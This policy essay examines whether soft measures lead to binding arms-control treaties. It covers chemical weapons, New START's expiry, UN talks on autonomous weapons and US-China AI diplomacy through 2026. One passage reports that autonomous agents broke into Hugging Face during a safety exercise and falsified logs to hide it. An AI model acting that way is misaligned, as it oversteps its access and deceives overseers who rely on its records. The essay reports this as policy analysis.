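Governments kept the promise on chemical weapons most fully, though the "early" agreement took 21 years. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately because they looked easier to ban. Several governments objected that this would remove the pressure to ban chemical weapons, and Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention was meant to reassure them. For more than a decade their fear seemed justified. The deadlock broke after Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population,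 and after the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice in 1987. By 1990 the superpowers had agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

CNAS argues that for most states, the suffering chemical weapons cause and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh the weapons' military value. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stocks. The clause kept chemical weapons on the agenda while governments had reasons to avoid the subject, but the treaty came about because their interests changed.

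The promise of a full test ban took 33 years to produce a treaty, which is still not in force. The promise was weak because the 1963 treaty made it in the preamble, which states aims and does not impose duties. Non-nuclear states tried to strengthen it by amending the treaty, whose depositaries must call a conference if a third of the parties request one. The parties met in New York in January 1991 to consider turning the treaty into a full ban, but any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain refused.

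These states had more leverage four years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and, alongside that decision, adopted a non-binding text calling for a complete test ban by 1996. Negotiators met the deadline. By then the United States and Russia had stopped testing, and American laboratories were learning to maintain warheads with computer simulations. But the deadline probably mattered too, because the states that wanted a ban had just given the nuclear powers the indefinite extension in return. This is one of the few cases in which a non-binding commitment with a date led promptly to a treaty text.

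When they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they also gave up that leverage. Article VI sets no deadline for concluding disarmament negotiations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude them, but it cannot enforce this. The INF and START treaties can fairly count as partial performance. Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. Disarmament was not always the immediate cause, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest deadlock to Iran. Even so, Geo News reports that negotiators had already deleted a direct call for Washington and Moscow to begin talks on a successor to their last treaty, and they still could not agree on the weaker text.

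Governments kept these promises when they no longer placed much value on what they had promised to give up. The clauses did not change how much they valued it. Nuclear-armed states still value their arsenals highly, so they have not kept the promise in Article VI.

### After New START

The successor that disappeared from that draft would have replaced New START, which was signed in 2010. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits (*A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). For the treaty's last three years, each side could check the other's compliance only with its own intelligence.

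New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. The American objection was partly about China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports a speech in which Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate and said an extension would not have benefited the United States. Experts cited in the article put the American and Russian stockpiles at about 4,000 warheads each and expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. An equal cap would have to either let China build up or require deep cuts from the United States and Russia.

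For a few days an informal limit looked possible. The news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed observing the old caps for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Washington and Moscow had made a similar arrangement in 1977, when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired and each announced separately that it would keep observing the limits. But they were already negotiating a successor then, which they were not in 2026.

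Softer measures have outlasted the limits. On the day the treaty expired, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the two countries also still carry out risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches. The treaty lapsed because the United States wanted different terms and China would not accept them. Neither position depended on having a military dialogue, so the timing alone does not show that the dialogue substituted for the treaty.

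On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

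The three leaders also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original statement with helping to create the conditions for the INF and START treaties. But the five recognised nuclear powers had already repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and no treaty followed. Something other than the statement therefore probably led to the cuts after 1985.

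In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the Shenzhen dialogue useful but far from sufficient. He points out that the same three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles while Washington and Moscow negotiate a new framework.

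ECFR considers a smaller step, based on an observation by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in which all three countries would voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the promise would require little of Beijing. Satellites could verify much of this, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. A limit on launchers alone would still let countries put more warheads on each missile, as both superpowers did after 1972.

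## Are soft measures delaying a treaty on autonomous weapons?

In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments openly argue about whether soft measures are taking a treaty's place, a question historians usually have to settle afterwards. Some governments have said in writing that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others want those measures first, or want only those measures. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments extended them by two years without committing anyone to negotiate a treaty.

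Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Since about 1980, for example, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

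### A forum where every member has a veto

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have still agreed on binding rules, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which they adopted before armies had deployed such lasers widely. The United States had announced a few weeks earlier that it would not use them, so the ban required little of it.

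Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding and prohibit nothing. They affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. The last principle calls the CCW an appropriate framework for the subject, which later helped governments that wanted to keep the discussions there.

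In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the review conference in November 2026. The experts finished in September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But according to the news site RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Governments bargained over this non-binding text much as they would over a treaty, because it might become one. Shaffer and Pollack saw the same behaviour in talks on voluntary food standards.

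### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties open negotiations. On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue in informal sessions. Løvold (2026) follows the wording of the new mandate through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty.

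| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| **Thursday evening** | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| **Friday night** | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
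| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States was reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The Killer Robots Are Already Here"), a summary of the Guardian's report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

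The expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that leaves the way open to a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it regretted a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

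The verb in a mandate probably matters less than campaigners suggest. The committee that wrote the cybercrime convention was also told only to "elaborate" it, and the result was binding. But that committee's mandate specified a convention and did not require consensus. The CCW's new mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding and lets any party veto it.

### What governments say about confidence-building measures

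In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas finds that states with very different aims for the expert group supported CBMs. Some warned that CBMs should not be a substitute for a legally binding instrument, while others treated them as an important goal in themselves, not necessarily connected to a treaty.

| Who | Position on CBMs |
|---|---|
| **Group of states proposing a new protocol, 2022** | CBMs should not be a substitute for a binding instrument |
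| **Non-Aligned Movement and other states, 2022** | The same |
| **Pakistan, 2023** | CBMs complement binding rules but do not replace them |
| **Russia, 2022** | CBMs have a role in regional and global collective security, with no mention of a treaty |
| **Türkiye, 2023** | Take "a step-by-step approach" and give CBMs priority |
| **United Kingdom, 2023** | CBMs do not rule out a later treaty and would be needed to put one into practice |

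Britain also argued that a treaty "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". This is reasonable, since a ban would not establish how a government should respond when another country's drone malfunctions near its border. Pakistan's position is compatible with this point, but the two governments disagreed about whether the measures should wait for a treaty or go ahead without one.

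Puscas observes that states' statements about CBMs matched the positions they already held in the talks. This suggests that most governments' views on CBMs followed from their views on a treaty. Russia, for example, opposed a treaty before it wrote about CBMs in 2022.

Türkiye took the plainest stepping-stone view, that CBMs should create better conditions for moving forward. Antena 3 reports that in November 2026 Türkiye still preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. States never really tried CBMs, so this does not show that CBMs failed as a first step. Puscas found that governments had not discussed in any depth what CBMs for AI would contain. Her own suggestions include a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, talks between armed forces about their rules of engagement, and published summaries of how states review new weapons. Many delegates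 counted their attendance at the expert group as a CBM, as diplomats in the UN cyber talks did.

A treaty would not guarantee that confidence-building measures worked either. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report relevant activities each year, but Puscas describes their submissions as scant and inconsistent, and blames unwillingness more than a lack of staff.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

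The most developed soft measure on the subject, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, originated outside the CCW. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing governments say that their forces should test AI systems throughout their use, train the people who operate them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers far more than weapons, but it bans no weapon and has no means of checking compliance. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised text left that out, but the United States and China made a similar promise to each other in 2024.

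By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which did not want a binding treaty in 2026, but also Belgium and Ireland, which co-sponsored that year's proposal for negotiations. A government's endorsement therefore does not show whether it supports a treaty, and endorsing the declaration did not stop Belgium and Ireland from asking for one.

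The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | Support for its final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

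The documents from the summits on military AI set out principles and encourage further discussion. The Dutch have also taken the subject to the General Assembly, where their delegate presented a resolution in 2025 and told the First Committee, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The resolution proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. A treaty supporter could fairly see that as another process with no deadline. But by 2026 the summits were losing support among the strongest military powers. The United States did not sign at A Coruña, though it would have had good reason to if it were using voluntary principles to avoid binding ones.

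### Would opponents have blocked a treaty anyway?

The best evidence that soft measures are substituting for a treaty comes from the review conference. President Trump and President Xi had just met in Shenzhen and discussed human control over military AI, and American delegates in Geneva mentioned those talks while declining to accept a binding treaty. This is close to what critics of soft measures predict, because a government facing a demand for binding law pointed to an informal understanding with no agreed text.

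The United States and Russia were already rejecting treaty negotiations in 2018, before the guiding principles, the Political Declaration or the first REAIM summit. Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are enough, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. Both countries are developing autonomous weapons and do not want to limit their options. Under a consensus rule, either could have blocked a protocol even if no one had proposed voluntary measures. Soft measures have therefore probably not prevented a treaty that includes both countries.

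Soft measures may have delayed a treaty among the states that want one. More than 100 countries called for new law in November, and they can write it without Russia's consent. No state has a veto in the General Assembly's First Committee, which approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The 2024 vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the resolution led to the first talks in New York open to all states. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots: UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the full Assembly that December, and that China, India, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained.

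More governments voted for these resolutions than are prepared to negotiate a treaty. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, as did Britain, France and Germany, which preferred a non-binding outcome. The resolutions also sent the subject back to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that in November 2025 the First Committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted that text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States voted against it this time.

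Russia has for years called the CCW the best forum for the issue and opposed moving it elsewhere. In November it used the forum's rules to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate. This most closely fits the capture of a forum, one of the ways a soft measure can take the place of a limit. The treaty's supporters went along with it because they hoped to bring in the major military powers, and they kept hoping partly because the talks kept producing principles, elements and mandates. The delay is probably due more to the open-ended talks than to any particular confidence-building measure.

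### The landmine and cluster-munition route

Supporters of two earlier bans negotiated them outside the CCW after its parties did not agree to them. In May 1996 the parties agreed to restrict antipersonnel landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa and challenged them to return within 14 months to sign one. They negotiated the text in Oslo, where they could take decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree at their review conference to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started a separate process within three months, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting.

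The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They and other large military powers later supported a weaker, legally binding protocol in the CCW that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 ban, opposed it because they feared that a partial ban would make the remaining weapons look acceptable. The proposal collapsed in 2011. Supporters of a strong treaty can therefore be as worried by a weak treaty as by a non-binding declaration.

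Leaving the forum achieved a good deal. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and even some countries outside it largely stopped using landmines for many years. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they might need mines and withdrew from the treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster-munition ban.

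Autonomous weapons are less suited to this route. Landmines and cluster munitions had injured many civilians, often long after the fighting ended, which gave campaigners evidence that few governments could ignore. Most armies could also manage without them. Autonomy could offer larger military advantages, and armies are adopting it quickly in drones because it lets the drones keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

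Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person to approve the strike, and an update could change that overnight. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. States could verify some of those rules by examining records of past attacks, if the weapon's owner kept honest records and agreed to share them. Otherwise, a treaty among willing states would create legal obligations and perhaps some stigma, but its limits would not be verified.

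The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the cybercrime convention. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest First Committee resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns each did so within months of a disappointing conference. The new mandate will have delayed supporters only slightly if a government invites others to a separate negotiation early in 2027, but by two years if they wait for the experts to finish in 2028 and Russia then blocks a protocol.

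## What have soft measures on frontier AI led to so far?

Diplomacy on frontier AI began in earnest in November 2023, much later than the talks on autonomous weapons. In three years it has produced summits, UN bodies, company pledges and a dialogue between the United States and China, but no international limit on how capable a system anyone may build. The lack of a limit is only weak evidence against the stepping-stone view, since the CFE Treaty came fifteen years after the Helsinki measures. Better evidence is whether commitments have grown stricter and what made governments take each step.

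| US-China meeting | What the two governments agreed | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| **Woodside, November 2023** | To hold talks on AI risks | Separate statements |
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Nothing further | Separate summaries |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate statements |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | To set up an AI dialogue | Chinese announcement, American remarks |
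| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate statements |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | None for this understanding |

### From Woodside to Lima

According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article, President Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside, California, about setting up an emergency line for AI. Six months after the Woodside meeting, a large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.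 They had some reason to doubt Washington's interest in shared restraint, because it was already limiting China's computing power without China's consent.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this. Accounts from Geneva suggest the talks contributed less, though a failed meeting can still show officials which subjects are narrow enough to agree on. The promise also required little, since the United States had adopted much the same rule as national policy in 2022 and there is no public evidence that China planned to let software order a nuclear strike.

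Under the Lima statement, a government could leave the final decision to use nuclear weapons to a human and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. People often suppose the statement covers more than this, and the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

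Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal" and says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. The administration showed little interest, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. So the one soft measure that had succeeded led to nothing for about eighteen months, though the change of president explains the gap at least as well as any weakness in the measure.

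### Mythos and the return to talks

In the spring of 2026, the American developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that many in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This was a sharp change for Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the paper that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue between their governments.

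The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, happened too late to have prompted that decision. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The attack may have made officials more interested in an incident channel in September, but American officials had already been exploring one in May, and the Chinese had wanted one in 2023. Analysts now mention the attack mainly as an example of the kind of incident a channel would be used for.

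The hotline proposal probably came from the earlier talks, and Mythos gave both governments a reason to take it up. Similarly, in the Helsinki process, earlier measures influenced the form of a treaty that came about mainly for other reasons. The effect may be smaller here, because a hotline is an obvious idea to anyone who remembers the Cold War, and officials could have thought of it without Woodside.

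The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, and that he expected to build American practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world". On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a passive place in rules that the United States alone had defined. She does not speak for her government, but her complaint is close to the one Sullivan noticed. The Los Angeles Times describes the opposite risk for Washington, that Beijing will win concessions by stressing how far behind it is, a pattern the newspaper sees in earlier US-China diplomacy.

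These positions leave room for an exchange of warnings, but much less for agreement on the level of a cap.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The two governments announced the September agreement in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel about incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. By 28 September China was describing the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026), which is a different purpose from preventing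 accidents.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out a larger gap: it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a system to work, each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to handle the messages.

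Much would depend on the threshold for a warning. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet the first threshold but probably not the second. A low threshold would produce more warnings and more practice, but also require companies to reveal more about their failures to a foreign rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

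Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a clear reason to warn a rival about an accident, which the rival might otherwise mistake for an attack. But a government that had launched an attack might use the channel to pass it off as an accident, so the channel would be more credible if the receiving side could check some of what it was told, for instance against its own network records.

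The channel was still being set up in November. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no agreed threshold and no warning sent through the channel, though governments might keep such warnings secret. The delay is not yet unusual. The first Moscow-Washington hotline went into service in August 1963, about ten weeks after the two governments agreed to build it, but its engineers only had to connect two capitals, not decide what counted as an emergency.

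### What Shenzhen added

Before he left for China, Bessent described the dialogue more ambitiously. In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Exchanging testing methods would go beyond a hotline and could give the two governments shared measurements, which any later limit on capabilities would need.

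Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told reporters they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not list them. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times. Neither leader's public account mentioned an exchange of testing methods or results, though officials may have discussed testing in private. Experts interviewed by VOA before the meeting had set a low standard for success, namely a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks. It is hard to confirm even that from what the governments have published.

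The understanding on military decisions was the most specific result, but Bessent described it inconsistently. In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would breach the first version but not the second. The second, narrower version is easier to reconcile with American plans, since Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary (now called the Secretary of War), had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones.

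The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions than the Lima statement, but it is softer because the two governments put only the Lima commitment in writing.

The talks did not slow the technological competition. On 16 November the US Commerce Department said it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

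Some evidence suggests that the summits affected the timing of American restrictions. When reporters asked Trump that week about divisions in his administration over chips, he said "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that, according to American media, he had put off tougher limits. If so, the diplomacy delayed a restriction that the United States could impose alone, and the two countries had no agreed limit that it could have delayed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear, which would mean that the dialogue did not displace anything larger.

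### The summits and the UN

The wider diplomacy started two weeks before Woodside, at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | Main document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Ministers' statement on identifying thresholds of severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
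| **Paris, February 2025** | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed |

The summits came closest to a limit in Seoul, where ministers planned to work out, before the Paris summit, at what point a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. An agreed threshold could have become the basis for a rule, but the Paris statement contained none, and the hosts had by then turned the agenda towards investment and public benefit. More than 80 countries, including both major powers, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was easier to agree on because it committed them to less. Over the four summits, the commitment on severe risks became weaker and nothing became binding. The Council of Europe's convention, the only binding international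 text on AI, came out of a separate process and does not limit capabilities.

Bletchley's most durable product is probably the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy institutes, cited the report in an essay arguing that AI's risks had become a global problem. According to aisafetychina, the essay also gave Mythos as an example and warned that loss of control over AI could cause trouble in nuclear, biological and financial systems. Two years earlier, Chinese officials in Geneva had treated similar warnings as academic. Shoker and colleagues expected shared evidence to have this kind of effect, but Mythos may have been more persuasive than the report, and an institute's essay is not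 government policy.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments limited both to non-military uses of AI and asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

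Parties to the Montreal Protocol used the ozone panels' assessments to tighten limits. But those panels reported to a conference that could change binding schedules. The AI panel reports to a forum for discussion, so governments that accept its findings have no binding rules to revise in response.

### Which promises lasted?

Companies have made more precise promises than governments. At the time of the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish the risk levels they would consider intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

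Anthropic had adopted a similar rule for itself in 2023, pledging to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change illustrates why a promise by one competitor is fragile. A company that pauses alone loses its position and may not make anyone safer if others continue, so the pledge is hardest to keep when the race is closest. A limit that bound all the leading developers would remove part of that problem.

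Voluntary promises have also helped to produce binding law, though only within countries. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the act's findings, legislators noted that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that the reports were not consistent enough and should be mandatory. This is unusually direct evidence that voluntary measures can be a stepping stone to binding law, because the lawmakers named the practice they were making mandatory.

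The resulting act is still a transparency rule. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the act would not have forced Anthropic to keep its pause pledge. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a domestic step that Triolo thinks must come before an international channel can work. But the reports go to a state emergency office rather than to the officials in Washington who would contact Beijing.

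The federal government preferred a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed one on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company can abandon the accord without breaking the law, but a developer that violates California's act can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

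A legally binding rule may not last. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. State laws are harder for a president to remove. In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge those he considered harmful, but he needs a court or Congress to override them.

### Do soft measures make racing look responsible?

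The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation before there were summits on frontier AI. He belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, and was asked to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In a newspaper article that year, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, he complained that the group, which had many members from industry, had softened the red lines into "critical concerns". He argued that industry encouraged debates about ethics to delay real regulation.

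The guidelines may have delayed binding regulation, but they did not replace it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, one of the practices Metzinger had wanted to rule out. The act does not apply to military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, another of his red lines.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who founded the French organisation SaferAI, argued that frontier developers' policies, such as Anthropic's, used vague thresholds, and that calling them responsible gave the public unwarranted reassurance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of such policies, replied in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023) that they made effective regulation more likely. He said he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely. Both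 views have since gained some support. California's law fits Christiano's expectation, and Anthropic's retreat in 2026 shows that Campos was right not to rely on the policies.

The charge is harder to apply to Washington's side of the US-China talks, because Trump defends the race in public and so has little need of a dialogue to disguise it. At the press conference where he mentioned joint guardrails, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In September he had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

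China may have more to gain from appearances. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute at a Taiwanese university, says in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that Beijing's goal in the three summits of 2026 was to "keep talking", and that it succeeded. He was describing the whole relationship, including trade, and an analyst in Taiwan has reasons to distrust Beijing. But China's approach to the summits would look much the same whether it wanted a long negotiation or only a reputation as a responsible power.

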